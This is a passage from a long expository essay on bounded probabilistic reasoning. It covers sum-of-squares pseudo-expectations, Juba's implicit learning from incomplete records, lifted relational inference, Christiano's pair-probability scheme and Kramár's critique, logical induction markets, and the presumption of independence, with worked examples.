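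The bound of 0.72 is true, though less precise than it could be. The actual distribution passes the squares test at every degree, so the actual value of p is always in her range, and raising the degree can only narrow that range. When she believed an unsatisfiable parity system, her premises conflicted and her degree was too low to detect it. Here the premises all hold for the actual distribution, so they can't conflict, and her limited degree only makes her bounds less precise.

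As with the bettor's prices, she loses this protection if she treats a single value from the range as her estimate. Some other methods return a single number, often by choosing the distribution with the highest entropy, roughly the one that assumes least beyond the stated facts. In this example, that distribution makes the statements independent and gives 0.81, which could be wrong by up to 0.09.

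### Facts about every case and facts about averages

*Polynomial-Time Probabilistic Reasoning with Partial Observations via Implicit Learning in Probability Logics* (Juba, 2019) turns this kind of calculation into a general system of deduction. The exact problem is NP-hard, so Juba limits the degree.

The reasoner can use two kinds of premise. A support premise holds in every case that can occur, such as "the level of this protein is never negative". A moment premise concerns an average, such as "at least 10% of people have a high level". She may multiply a support premise by any square within her degree, because multiplying a quantity that is never negative by a square cannot make it negative. She may multiply a moment premise only by a positive constant, because a quantity with a positive average can have a negative average within the group selected by a square.

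Juba's example uses the protein. Let L be a person's level, and let H be 1 if the level is above 10 and 0 otherwise. If H averages at least 0.1, then L must average at least 1, because

L − 1 = 10(H − 0.1) + H(L − 10) + (1 − H)²L − L(H² − H).

The first term on the right has a nonnegative average by the moment premise. The second is never negative because L is above 10 whenever H is 1. The third is never negative because it is a square times a nonnegative level, and the last is always 0.

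To look for such a proof by computer, she adds the opposite of the conclusion to the premises, say that L averages at most 0.99, and checks whether any pseudo-expectation satisfies them all. If none does, she has proved the conclusion. By trying different numbers in place of 0.99, she can find the best bound available at her degree. She can also ask about conditional probabilities, for example by writing "At most 30% of people with symptom b have disease a" as the statement that ab − 0.3b averages at most 0.

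Low degrees cover a lot of standard probability theory. An example is Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average. Suppose X has average 0 and variance 1, and let T be 1 when X² is at least k and 0 otherwise. Then

X² − kT = (1 − T)²X² + T(X² − k) + X²(T − T²).

The first two terms on the right are never negative and the last is always 0, so the left side is never negative. Its average is 1 minus k times the probability of T, so this degree-4 proof shows that the probability is at most 1/k.

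The method can also do some purely logical reasoning. For example, it can show that the first section's four clauses on x and y can't all be true. Assuming that x is true quickly leads to a contradiction, and so does assuming that x is false. Juba writes each clause as an inequality, such as x + (1 − y) ≥ 1 for "x or not y". At degree 2, a reasoner who treats x and y as fair coins satisfies all four inequalities on average and misses the contradiction, but at degree 4 she finds it. More generally, Juba shows that a fixed degree is enough for refutations that nest such trial assumptions to a fixed depth. Carlos Ansótegui and colleagues had found that many formulas from industry need less nesting than difficult random ones.

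For a fixed degree, the computation takes polynomial time if the proof's coefficients are not too large. Juba's theorem includes this condition, which avoids the problem O'Donnell found with enormous coefficients. Like the bettor's buying prices, the computed bounds approach the exact ones as the degree rises, as long as every quantity has a bounded range.

### Learning from incomplete records

Some premises may have to come from data, and real records often have missing values. The usual approach is to fit an explicit model of the whole distribution and calculate with it, but no efficient method is known in general for finding the structure of such a model when values are missing. Juba puts the incomplete records directly into the semidefinite program without fitting a model.

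*Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning* (Ge, Juba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about a drug trial. Drug A shrinks a mouse's tumour 30% of the time, but the laboratory doesn't know this. Its records always show which drug a mouse received, but a fault in the imaging equipment hides 20% of the results. A drug must shrink more than 80% of tumours to advance to the next stage.

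In 1,000 records for Drug A, we would expect about 240 to show that the tumour shrank, 560 to show that it didn't, and 200 to be blank. Whatever the blanks would have shown, the drug worked in between 24% and 44% of these mice. By Hoeffding's inequality, the drug's true rate is within about 4.3 percentage points of the sample's rate with 95% probability. The true rate is therefore at most about 48%, and the drug fails. This conclusion doesn't assume that the results went missing at random, so it would hold even if the equipment failed more often when a tumour had shrunk.

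In the full method, each record has its own moment matrix for its missing values, so the reasoner in effect holds a separate pseudo-expectation about each record's gaps. Each pseudo-expectation must satisfy the support premises after she fills in the observed values. The program then requires her estimates for the whole population to match the average over the records, within a margin for sampling error.

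Juba proves two guarantees, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a δ that she chooses:

- If the premises she entered are true, the program doesn't reject them.
- Suppose the premises she entered are false, and a short refutation would exist if she also knew certain facts that the data support. Then the program rejects them, even though nobody told her those facts.

He calls the learning implicit because the reasoner never lists the facts she has learned, and there could be far too many to list. A bound deduced from true premises alone is certain, but a bound that uses data is true only with high probability, because the sample might be unrepresentative.

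The guarantee, however, requires the visible values to confirm the missing facts in at least a fraction 1 − 1/(2S) of cases, where S limits the size of the refutation (for true-or-false variables, roughly its number of terms). When S is 100, this is 99.5%. A fact that the records confirm only 80% of the time qualifies only if S is at most 2.5. The number of records needed grows like S²(d log n + log(1/δ)), where n is the number of variables and d the degree. With 50 variables, degree 4, S = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is about 186,000 before any constant factor. The method may do better in practice, but Juba reports no experiments.

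He also points out that the reasoner can't always express independence. To say that x and y are independent, she would write E[xy] = E[x]E[y]. This equation multiplies two unknowns, and a semidefinite program allows only linear equations between its unknowns. If she knows that x has probability exactly 0.9, she can write E[xy] = 0.9·E[y] instead, which gives 0.81 in the opening example. If she knows only that both probabilities are at least 0.9, she can't use their independence in this way.

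### Statements about everyone

So far, the reasoner has needed a separate variable for every fact. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (Ge, Juba and Nilsson, 2025) extends the system to general statements about objects and the relations between them, even when the reasoner doesn't know how many objects exist.

Their example concerns the Roman rivals Antony and Octavian. One premise is that if any two people are in a love triangle with a third, they are at war with probability at least 0.75. Another is that everyone except Antony and Cleopatra is certainly in a love triangle with those two. Let W be 1 if Antony and Octavian are at war, and let T be 1 if they are in a love triangle with Cleopatra. The product W(1 − T) is always 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and at degree 4 its estimate can't be negative. This gives

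Ẽ[W] ≥ Ẽ[WT] ≥ 0.75·Ẽ[T] = 0.75.

The premises apply to every possible person, so writing them out name by name would give an infinite list. Ge and colleagues keep only the names that appear in the premises or the question (the "constants") and add k generic names to stand for everyone else, where k is the largest number of variables in any one statement. In the example k is 3, because a love triangle involves three people.

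Symmetry reduces the problem further. The premises don't distinguish one generic name from another, so swapping two of them turns any acceptable set of estimates into another acceptable set. The average over all such swaps is also acceptable, and it gives the same estimate to facts that differ only in their generic names, so the program needs only one unknown for each class of such facts. This doesn't require real people to be alike. The reasoner must treat Octavian as a constant if the question is about him, since it would otherwise be asking about everyone at once.

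For fixed d and k, the running time is polynomial in the number of constants and the size of the premises, and doesn't depend on how many people exist. Many earlier methods use weighted model counting, which adds up the weights of all possible worlds that fit the premises. Efficient versions are known only for certain statements with two variables, and researchers believe some statements with three are intractable.

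The programs can still be very large. The question about Antony and Octavian involves three constants and three generic names, which give 36 possible wars and 216 possible love triangles, counting cases such as a war with oneself. At degree 4, the program has about 167 million estimates. Treating the generic names as interchangeable merges at most six estimates into one, so almost 28 million remain, even though the deduction takes one line by hand. Someone who knew which facts mattered could use a much smaller program.

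### Whether a few names are enough

Ge and colleagues also state a completeness theorem: if the infinite list of premises has a refutation of degree d, then so does the short list with only k generic names. The theorem is false as stated. In their proof, they check the premises one at a time and don't consider squares that combine more than k generic names.

Suppose the premise is that exactly one of any two people is honest. It has two variables, so the short list uses two generic names. The short list has no refutation, because two people can satisfy the premise if one is honest and the other is not. But among any three people, at least two are honest or at least two are dishonest, so three or more people cannot satisfy the premise, and the infinite list has a refutation of degree 2.

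A third generic name would fix this example, but no fixed number is always enough. Suppose each person has a value of +1 or −1, and the product of any two people's values averages −0.01. For n people, the estimate for the square of the total is n − 0.01n(n − 1), which is negative only when n is at least 102. A reasoner working at degree 2 with fewer than 102 names would therefore not detect the inconsistency.

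The gap doesn't make any of her bounds false. If the premises hold for everyone, they hold for the names on the short list, so any refutation she finds is valid. She may miss some conclusions that she could derive from the full list at the same degree, and her ranges may be wider than the theorem guarantees.

### General statements from data

The 2026 paper on implicit learning combines incomplete records with statements about objects. Its method uses one fixed set of names for all the records, so that the reasoner follows the same objects throughout. Otherwise, in a lottery, she could pick out the winning ticket in each draw and conclude that tickets always win. To estimate one ticket's chances, she has to follow that ticket through every draw.

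As printed, the paper's guarantees require the number of records to grow exponentially with the number of separate facts. For ten facts at degree 2, the formula gives more than 5 billion records, before multiplying by S². This may be a slip, because Juba's original argument needs a number that grows only with the logarithm, and the paper's claim of polynomial time depends on that smaller number. The paper does not claim that the method scales in practice.

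A record that covers only some objects can't confirm that a statement is true of all of them, even if it shows no exceptions. Ge and Juba (2026), in *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning*, work out when a lack of visible exceptions is good evidence. Suppose each record describes part of a different forest, and the statement is "all squirrels are grey". If observers never record squirrels of other colours, the data look the same whether the statement is true or false, no matter how many records there are.

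They therefore assume that whenever a forest contains an exception, its record shows one with probability at least η. If η is 0.1 and more than 5% of forests contain an exception, more than 0.5% of records show one. About 600 records without an exception would then give 95% confidence that at least 95% of forests have only grey squirrels. But the reasoner can't learn η from the records, so it has to know something about how the observers work.

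Ge and Juba prove their results for ordinary logical deduction with true-or-false statements, and leave extending them to probabilistic relational logics as an open problem.

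## Probabilities of logical sentences stored in pairs

A reasoner doing mathematics keeps gaining premises, because each proof adds a fact and often brings new sentences to consider. In his 2014 report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, Paul Christiano, then a student at UC Berkeley, proposed a way for a reasoner with limited computing power to assign probabilities to such sentences. The report deals with first-order logic, a standard language for mathematics that can express statements such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes".

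*New report*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints Christiano's summary. He wanted an algorithm to assign probabilities to sentences and update those probabilities on observations in a reasonable amount of time. He wrote that the main difficulty is relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner while still letting the reasoner draw useful conclusions and learn correctly from evidence.

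Under exact coherence, if A implies B, then A can't be more probable than B, even if nobody has noticed the implication. One way to relax this rule is to apply it only once the reasoner has proved the implication, but that leaves open what she should believe before then.

*Thoughts on logical Dutch book arguments* defends such a standard, similar to Hacking's, by imagining a bookmaker who knows only the logical facts the reasoner has already worked out. If the reasoner has found that "not A" leads to a contradiction, she must give A probability 1, or the bookmaker can exploit her.

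### What the table records

János Kramár discussed Christiano's scheme in a forum post based on conversations with Charlie Steiner at a workshop on logical uncertainty. The reasoner keeps a list of sentences φ₁, …, φₙ, which grows and shrinks as she explores. For each sentence she stores a probability pᵢ, and for each pair she stores the probability pᵢⱼ that both are true.

The pair probabilities let her record logical relationships, which single probabilities can't express. If she has proved that φ₁ implies φ₂, she sets p₁₂ equal to p₁. If she has proved that they contradict each other, she sets p₁₂ to 0. For 1,000 sentences she stores 500,500 numbers, while a full distribution would need a probability for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of true and false.

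Let xᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. Under any genuine distribution, the average of xᵢxⱼ is pᵢⱼ, where pᵢᵢ means pᵢ. The table of pair probabilities is therefore a moment matrix, so it can't have a negative eigenvalue. Christiano uses this fact in section 2.4 of his report.

This test is the squares condition for a pseudo-expectation of degree 2, as long as the list includes a sentence that she knows to be true, such as "φ₁ or not φ₁". The row for that sentence corresponds to the row for the constant 1 in the moment matrix. The test is much weaker without that row. For example, if two sentences each have probability 0.9, their two-row table passes for any joint probability from −0.9 to 0.9. Adding a sentence known to be true raises the lower limit to 0.72, the degree-2 bound from the last section. If she also requires a genuine distribution for each pair, as Kramár does, the lower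 limit rises to the exact value of 0.8.

### Learning one sentence

Suppose the reasoner learns that φ₁ is true. The new probability of φᵢ should be p₁ᵢ/p₁, and she has stored both numbers. But the new probability that φᵢ and φⱼ are both true should be the probability that φ₁, φᵢ and φⱼ are all true, divided by p₁, and she has not stored probabilities for triples.

This is the same loss of degree as in the Max-Cut section, where each update lowered the degree by two. An update on degree-2 beliefs leaves degree 0, where the squares condition doesn't constrain her beliefs about sentences. The new single probabilities still lie between 0 and 1, because a genuine distribution for each pair keeps p₁ᵢ between 0 and p₁. But to continue, she has to fill in the new pair probabilities by some other rule.

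One option is to choose the highest-entropy distribution over all n sentences that matches the stored pair probabilities. Kramár notes that this is the Ising model from statistical physics, in which the logarithm of each outcome's probability is a sum of contributions from single sentences and pairs. Using the model requires a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and finding it is intractable in general. The calculation is easy if the pairs that contribute form a network without loops. Methods for other networks either take time exponential in how tangled the network is or give only approximate answers.

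She can do less computation by considering only φ₁, φᵢ and φⱼ. The stored numbers, together with the probability t that all three are true, determine the probabilities of the eight possible outcomes. She chooses t to maximise the entropy of these eight probabilities, which requires solving a cubic equation. She can do this separately for each new pair.

This local rule gives no answer if no joint distribution over the three sentences matches their stored probabilities. This happens with the three coins from the second section, where each sentence "coin i shows heads" has probability 1/2 and any two of them are both true with probability 1/8.

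The local rule can make the stored table incoherent even when it starts out exactly coherent. Kramár wasn't sure whether the updated table would always pass the squares test, and a small example shows that it can fail. Suppose exactly three of five sentences are true, with all ten possibilities equally likely. Each sentence then has probability 0.6, and any two are both true with probability 0.3. After the reasoner learns φ₁, exactly two of the other four are true, so each of the four should have probability 1/2 and each pair of them 1/6.

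For each group of three sentences, the local rule gives t ≈ 0.092 instead of the correct 0.1. It gives each new pair a probability of 0.092/0.6, or about 0.153. The estimate for (x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 2)² is then

4 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.153 − 4 × 2 + 4 ≈ −0.16,

although the true value is 0. The error arises because the rule ignores the other two sentences. It gives a probability of about 0.008 to the case where all three sentences in the group are false, but only two of the five can be false.

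### Truth values as Gaussian numbers

Christiano's scheme avoids negative squares by treating truth values as if they were real numbers. As Kramár describes it, the reasoner imagines numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with average 0, chosen so that their average products match her table. A simple formula gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such distributions differ. When she learns φ₁, she can move to a nearby distribution that fits the new fact.

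Kramár objects that the result doesn't obey the ordinary rule for conditional probability, p₁ᵢ/p₁. Suppose φ₁ and φ₂ are independent and each has probability 1/2, so both are true with probability 1/4. A simple version of the update moves to the closest Gaussian distribution in which the entry for φ₁ is 1. This raises the entry for φ₂ to 5/8, although learning an unrelated sentence should leave it at 1/2.

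Kramár therefore proposes a Gaussian that matches the averages of the truth values as well as their products. Among all distributions over real numbers with these averages, it has the highest entropy. If she conditions it on x₁ = 1, the new average of xᵢ is exactly p₁ᵢ/p₁. The new covariance of xᵢ and xⱼ is

cᵢⱼ − c₁ᵢc₁ⱼ/c₁₁,

where cᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ is the old covariance and c₁₁ = p₁(1 − p₁) is the old variance of x₁. Adding the product of the new averages gives an estimate for the new pair. These estimates always pass the squares test, because they come from a genuine distribution, though one over real numbers. The method resembles the second step of Goemans and Williamson's algorithm, but it never converts the numbers back into true and false.

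The cost is that a truth value no longer equals its own square. In the example with five sentences, the two rules make different mistakes after she learns φ₁:

| Estimate after learning φ₁ | Correct value | Local maximum entropy | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₂ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| "φ₂ and φ₂" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| "φ₂ and φ₃" | 0.167 | 0.153 | 0.175 |
| Square of (number true among the other four, minus 2) | 0 | −0.16 | 0 |

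The gap between φ₂ and "φ₂ and φ₂" can be much larger, because conditioning a Gaussian never increases a variance. Suppose φ₂ has probability 0.99, φ₁ has probability 0.02, and both are true with probability 0.01. Learning that φ₁ is true should lower the probability of φ₂ to 0.5 and raise its variance from 0.0099 to 0.25. Conditioning the Gaussian gives φ₂ the correct mean of 0.5 but lowers its variance to 0.005, so "φ₂ and φ₂" is estimated at only 0.255 instead of 0.5. The reasoner would know almost nothing about whether φ₂ is true, but would treat its truth value as very likely to be close to one half.

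### A probability close to −1

A second update can give an impossible probability. In Kramár's example, three sentences each have probability 1/3, and each pair has a small probability ε of both being true. The table is coherent, since there is a genuine distribution in which exactly one sentence is true most of the time and two are true occasionally.

Suppose the reasoner learns φ₁ and φ₂. Each sentence had variance 2/9, and each pair had covariance c = ε − 1/9. Conditioning the Gaussian on x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives x₃ an average of

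1/3 + (4c/3)/(2/9 + c) = (15ε − 1)/(1 + 9ε).

For small ε this is close to −1. The correct answer is t/ε, where t is the probability that all three are true. The stored numbers don't determine t, because for any ε up to 1/6 it can be anything from 0 to ε.

| ε | Coherent range for φ₃ | Gaussian | Local maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 to 1 | −0.78 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0 to 1 | −0.17 | 0.03 |
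| 1/9 (independent sentences) | 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Kramár traces the error to the total x₁ + x₂ + x₃. It has average 1 and standard deviation √(6ε), which is about 0.24 when ε is 0.01, so the Gaussian is strongly concentrated near a total of 1. When the reasoner learns that two sentences are true, the total can stay near 1 only if the third truth value is near −1. A reasoner who remembered that truth values are 0 or 1 would conclude that the total is at least 2 and give up her earlier expectation that it is near 1.

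When ε is 0.01, the first update, on learning φ₁, correctly lowers the probabilities of φ₂ and φ₃ to 0.03 each. The probability that both are true must now lie between 0 and 0.03, but the Gaussian gives −0.146. The reasoner needs this number for her second update, and her original table didn't contain the probability that all three sentences are true, which would determine it. The impossible average of −3/2 for the five coins in the Max-Cut section arose for the same reason, except that those estimates had degree 4 and lasted for two updates.

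### Keeping the numbers in range

Kramár considers requiring updated probabilities to stay between 0 and 1, and then choosing the closest Gaussian that meets this requirement. This prevents a value of −0.78, but the result depends on the order in which the reasoner learns things, so two reasoners with the same initial table and evidence could end up with different beliefs.

He also suggests restricting the numbers to a sphere. If yᵢ = 2xᵢ − 1, then yᵢ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, so the squares of the yᵢ must add up to n. The sphere is the set of all lists of real numbers that satisfy this equation. For the three sentences, learning φ₁ and φ₂ sets y₁ and y₂ to 1, so y₃² must be 3 − 2 = 1, and y₃ is 1 or −1. The third sentence is then either true or false, and its probability can't be negative. Variances can also increase after an update, as they should.

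With more sentences, the sphere constrains each truth value less. If there are 100 and the reasoner has learned two, the equation still allows one of the others to have a truth value of about 5.4, with the rest at one half. The last value is certain to be 0 or 1 only when she has learned all the others. Kramár also says that the constants needed to work with these distributions seem hard to compute, and he doubts that the ordinary rule p₁ᵢ/p₁ would still hold. I think the Gaussian is the better choice for a single update, because it at least gets each individual probability right, but neither method is a sound basis for a long series of updates.

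### Storing more than pairs

The reasoner could avoid guessing by storing probabilities for larger groups of sentences. If she stores a genuine distribution for every group of three, the first update gives correct probabilities for pairs, and the second gives correct probabilities for single sentences. For 1,000 sentences, there are about 166 million groups of three. Each further update she wants to guarantee requires groups with one more sentence.

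A sum-of-squares reasoner would need degree 6 to guarantee the same protection through two updates. Since x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂(1 − x₃) both equal their own squares, neither can have a negative estimate at that degree. The probability of φ₃ after two updates must then lie between 0 and 1. But for 1,000 sentences, she would have to store about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ estimates.

In logic, the reasoner can store some of the triples without storing them all, because "φ₁ and φ₂" is itself a sentence. If she adds it to her list, its pair with φ₃ is the missing triple. Each such sentence adds only about 1,000 numbers to a table for 1,000 sentences. When she later learns φ₁ and φ₂, she can update on their conjunction in one step, using stored numbers to get every other single probability. She can therefore raise the degree just for the combinations she expects to matter, but she has to guess which ones will matter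 before she learns whether they are true.

### New proofs and new sentences

Some logical relationships let the reasoner work out missing triples from the stored pairs. Let A be the general statement "every whole number has property F", and let F₀ and F₁ be the statements that 0 and 1 have it. Suppose A has probability 0.1, F₀ and F₁ each have probability 0.5, and F₀ and F₁ are both true with probability 0.3. Finding that 0 has the property raises the probability of A to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Because A implies both F₀ and F₁, the probability that all three are true equals the probability of A. So if the reasoner then finds that 1 also has the property, it can update correctly, and the probability of A rises to 0.1/0.3, or one third.

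In his summary, Christiano treats a mathematical theory as a hidden structure that constrains physical observations, so those observations can provide evidence about mathematical facts. In the example, a reasoner who checks the two cases by running a program gains evidence about a statement that no finite run could confirm. A third check would need the probability that three particular numbers all have the property, which the table doesn't contain.

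A newly proved implication is harder to handle. Suppose A and B now stand for any two sentences, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and both are true with probability 0.2. The reasoner then proves that A implies B. This rules out the case "A and not B", which had probability 0.3, and leaves 0.7. She can update both sentences from stored numbers, to 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 for A and 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 for B. But for any other sentence C, the new probability is

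(Pr(C) − Pr(A and C) + Pr(A, B and C))/0.7,

which includes a triple. When she learned a sentence on her list, only the new pairs were missing. After a proof about two sentences, she may not even have enough information to find new single probabilities. She could have avoided this by adding "A implies B" to her list beforehand, along with its pairs, but a list of 1,000 sentences allows 999,000 possible implications.

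New sentences can also expose old mistakes. Suppose her table contains the three coin sentences, with each pair at 1/8, and she starts to consider the sentence "all three coins match". By counting cases, she can show that its probability must be

1 − 3/2 + 3/8 = −1/8.

No probability for the new sentence is acceptable, so she has to change her earlier estimates, even though she has learned nothing new about the coins. She finds the mistake by adding just one sentence, without raising the degree of all her estimates to 4.

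The reasoner then needs a rule for choosing which estimates to change. In *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) study this problem for a fixed set of events, looking for the probability distribution that best fits conflicting estimates, for example by minimising a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the coin sentences, a simple repair that treats all pairs alike would leave the probability for each coin at 1/2 and raise that for each pair from 1/8 to 1/6, which gives "all three coins match" probability 0. Finding the best fit generally requires searching the exactly coherent estimates, and the three-colouring example shows that even lists of single and pair probabilities can be hard to check for exact coherence.

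## Logical induction and heuristic estimators

Christiano's scheme leaves open how the reasoner should choose her first estimates, before she has proved anything about a sentence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) approaches this question by judging her estimates over time. She may make mistakes, as long as no efficient gambler can profit from them forever.

### A market in sentences

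Every day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for a ticket on each sentence of mathematics. The ticket pays 1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process lists theorems. By day n, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that reads the prices and computes how many tickets to buy or sell. It must compute its order for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. Its tickets have to be valued before anyone knows which sentences are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every plausible world. A plausible world is a way of calling sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems listed so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed level in any plausible world, but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is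 a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever. A trader can buy one ticket a day. Once the theorem is on the list, every ticket is worth 1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader gains 0.5 a day from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. If A costs 0.2 and B costs 0.3, ten tickets on each cost 5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, the tickets are worth at least 10, even if neither A nor B is ever listed.

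De Finetti's standard rules out any sure loss, but a logical inductor may lose any finite amount to any trader. The person in Savage's example can therefore sell a ticket on a digit of π for 0.1 to someone who has already computed the digit. Her prices are at fault only if some efficient method can win an unlimited total from such bets.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Prices depend on what traders will do, and traders react to prices, so there may be no price at which a given trader neither buys nor sells. For example, a trader could buy tickets on the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5" at every price below 0.5 and sell them at every other price. The criterion therefore covers only traders whose orders change continuously with prices. If such a trader buys at low prices and sells at high ones, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

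For a single trader, the algorithm looks for prices at which the trader can't gain. To show that such prices exist, we can define an operation on lists of prices. It adds to each price the number of tickets the trader would buy at those prices (negative if it would sell), then replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this operation leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only tickets that cost 1 and sells only tickets that cost 0, so it can't gain in any world. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one where the trader's gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ, which keeps the trader's total gain below 1.

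To handle every trader at once, the algorithm combines them into one:

1. It numbers the polynomial-time traders 1, 2, 3 and so on, and lets trader k start on day k.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget b, and shrinks the copy's orders so that it can't lose more than b in any plausible world.
3. It multiplies the orders of each copy by 2^(−k−b), adds them all up, and sets prices against the total.

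The copies together can lose at most 2, the sum of b·2^(−k−b) over all k and b. Each copy has a fixed share in the combined trader, so if one copy gained without limit, the combined trader would eventually gain more than 1. The prices prevent the combined trader from gaining that much, so no trader exploits the market.

The same sums show that trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b). With a budget of 1, this bound is about 6.3 million for trader 20 and has 302 digits for trader 1,000. The guarantee would therefore give little protection to a reasoner who really paid out on these tickets.

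### What a logical inductor learns

If the price of a sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 0.2 each time without ever holding more than one ticket. So every price converges to a limit. Similar traders force these limits to be coherent, so every theorem has price 1, and if two sentences A and B exclude each other, the price of "A or B" is the sum of their prices.

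Coherence in the limit puts no bound on how long the reasoner takes to get there. More usefully, she can recognise some patterns before deduction confirms them. Suppose a computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this in general. Anyone can confirm a single case by running the program, though larger inputs take longer. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, so a trader could buy a ticket on it whenever the price on day n was below 0.99, wait for the program to finish, and repeat. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach 1, even if deduction won't confirm that sentence for another billion days.

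The sum of the prices for "outputs 0", "outputs 1" and "outputs 2" on input n must also approach 1, although the reasoner may have no idea which is true. The same holds for any linear inequality between truth values, as long as a polynomial-time program can write out the sequence of inequalities and their coefficients stay bounded.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove what Savage wanted for remote digits of π. If no efficient test, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out digits that are more or less likely than usual to be 7, then the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 0.1. The theorem assumes without proof that the digits are hard to predict, just as the estimate of 1.2 in 10,000 for vertex 17 relies on the unproven assumption that cliques are hard to find.

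Logical inductors are also calibrated in the sense that if the fraction of true sentences among those priced near 0.8 converges, it converges to a value near 0.8. The fraction may not converge, however. Suppose, for example, that the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and every sentence in a block repeats the same unpredictable fact. A price of 0.5 is right for each sentence, but each new block makes up more than 90% of all the sentences so far, so the fraction that are true can keep swinging between below 10% and above 90%. This problem goes away if an efficient program can check each prediction before the next one is due. Pseudo-calibration compares averages over many random graphs instead of over time.

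Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others had earlier proposed a weaker standard, inductive coherence, which they first called uniform coherence. It requires the price of a contradiction to approach 0. For any efficiently written sequence of sentence triples in which exactly one sentence per triple is provably true, the total price of each triple must approach 1 along the sequence. And if each sentence in an efficiently written sequence implies the next, the price of the nth sentence on day n must converge. These conditions imply coherence in the limit, but they concern only logical relations, so they don't require a price of 0.1 for an unpredictable digit.

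### No guarantee for any particular day

All these results describe the long run. Someone could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a finite amount from one bad day. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that on day 17 prices B at 0.01 and "A and B" at 0.12, which would make the probability of A given B 1,200%. A pseudo-expectation can never assign these two values. The squares condition keeps the estimate for "A and B" at or below √0.01 = 0.1 at degree 2, and at or below 0.01 at degree 4.

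The reasoner also can't calculate how long she must wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and output a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof. The other looks for a margin such that the price is outside it on some day after the one the program output. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no program can calculate these days.

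The paper gives no running time for the algorithm, because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. The paper calls its account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The market could run faster if it allowed only faster traders, but it would then miss more patterns.

### Unsatisfiable systems in the market

Random parity equations show how different this standard is from passing low-degree tests. Suppose that on each day n a program writes out a system of 10n parity equations in n variables, and that no assignment satisfies more than 70% of the equations in any system. If the systems resemble random ones, a sum-of-squares reasoner of any fixed degree can be certain of every equation in every sufficiently large system.

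A logical inductor's average price for the equations in the day's system must eventually stay below 0.71, however close to 1 it started. A trader can sell 1/(10n) of a ticket on each equation, which brings in the average price and leaves the trader owing at most 0.7 in every plausible world. If the average price were above 0.71 on infinitely many days, the trader would gain without limit. The trader doesn't have to refute anything, so it could do the same with the large random 3-SAT formulas that no known efficient method refutes.

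The trader can win without a proof because the rules value its tickets only in worlds that respect "and", "or" and "not". Enforcing the budgets under these rules can take a lot of computation. To find the most a trader could lose, the algorithm searches all the truth assignments that fit the theorems so far, and this search includes the maximum satisfiability problem that makes de Finetti's bookmaker's stakes hard to check. So the polynomial limit applies to the traders, while the reasoner who withstands them may need far more computing power than they have. A sum-of-squares reasoner uses only a polynomial amount of computation, but she can stay wrong about these systems forever.

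### Assuming independence

A logical inductor learns to rely on a style of argument when that style has led to good predictions. It doesn't automatically change the probability it assigns to a conjecture when someone presents a convincing informal argument. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask for a rule that does respond to such arguments.

Their standard example is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we know of no connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", we can treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This default is called the presumption of independence. Under it, we expect about 1.2 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 and infinitely many overall, though nobody has proved that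 there are infinitely many.

However, whether x is prime is connected to whether x + 2 is prime. Two independent numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, but x and x + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, which doubles the estimate. Two independent numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, but x and x + 2 do so with probability 1/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The correction for 5 is 15/16, and the corrections for all primes together raise the estimate by about 32%. The corrected estimate for the range from 10,000 to 10,100 is 1.6 pairs. The range actually contains four, which is somewhat high but could easily be chance.

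A new argument can also overturn an estimate completely. For x and x + 1, the default estimate again predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, until we notice that one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty about chance from the possibility that someone will find a new argument, and use probabilities to express only the first.

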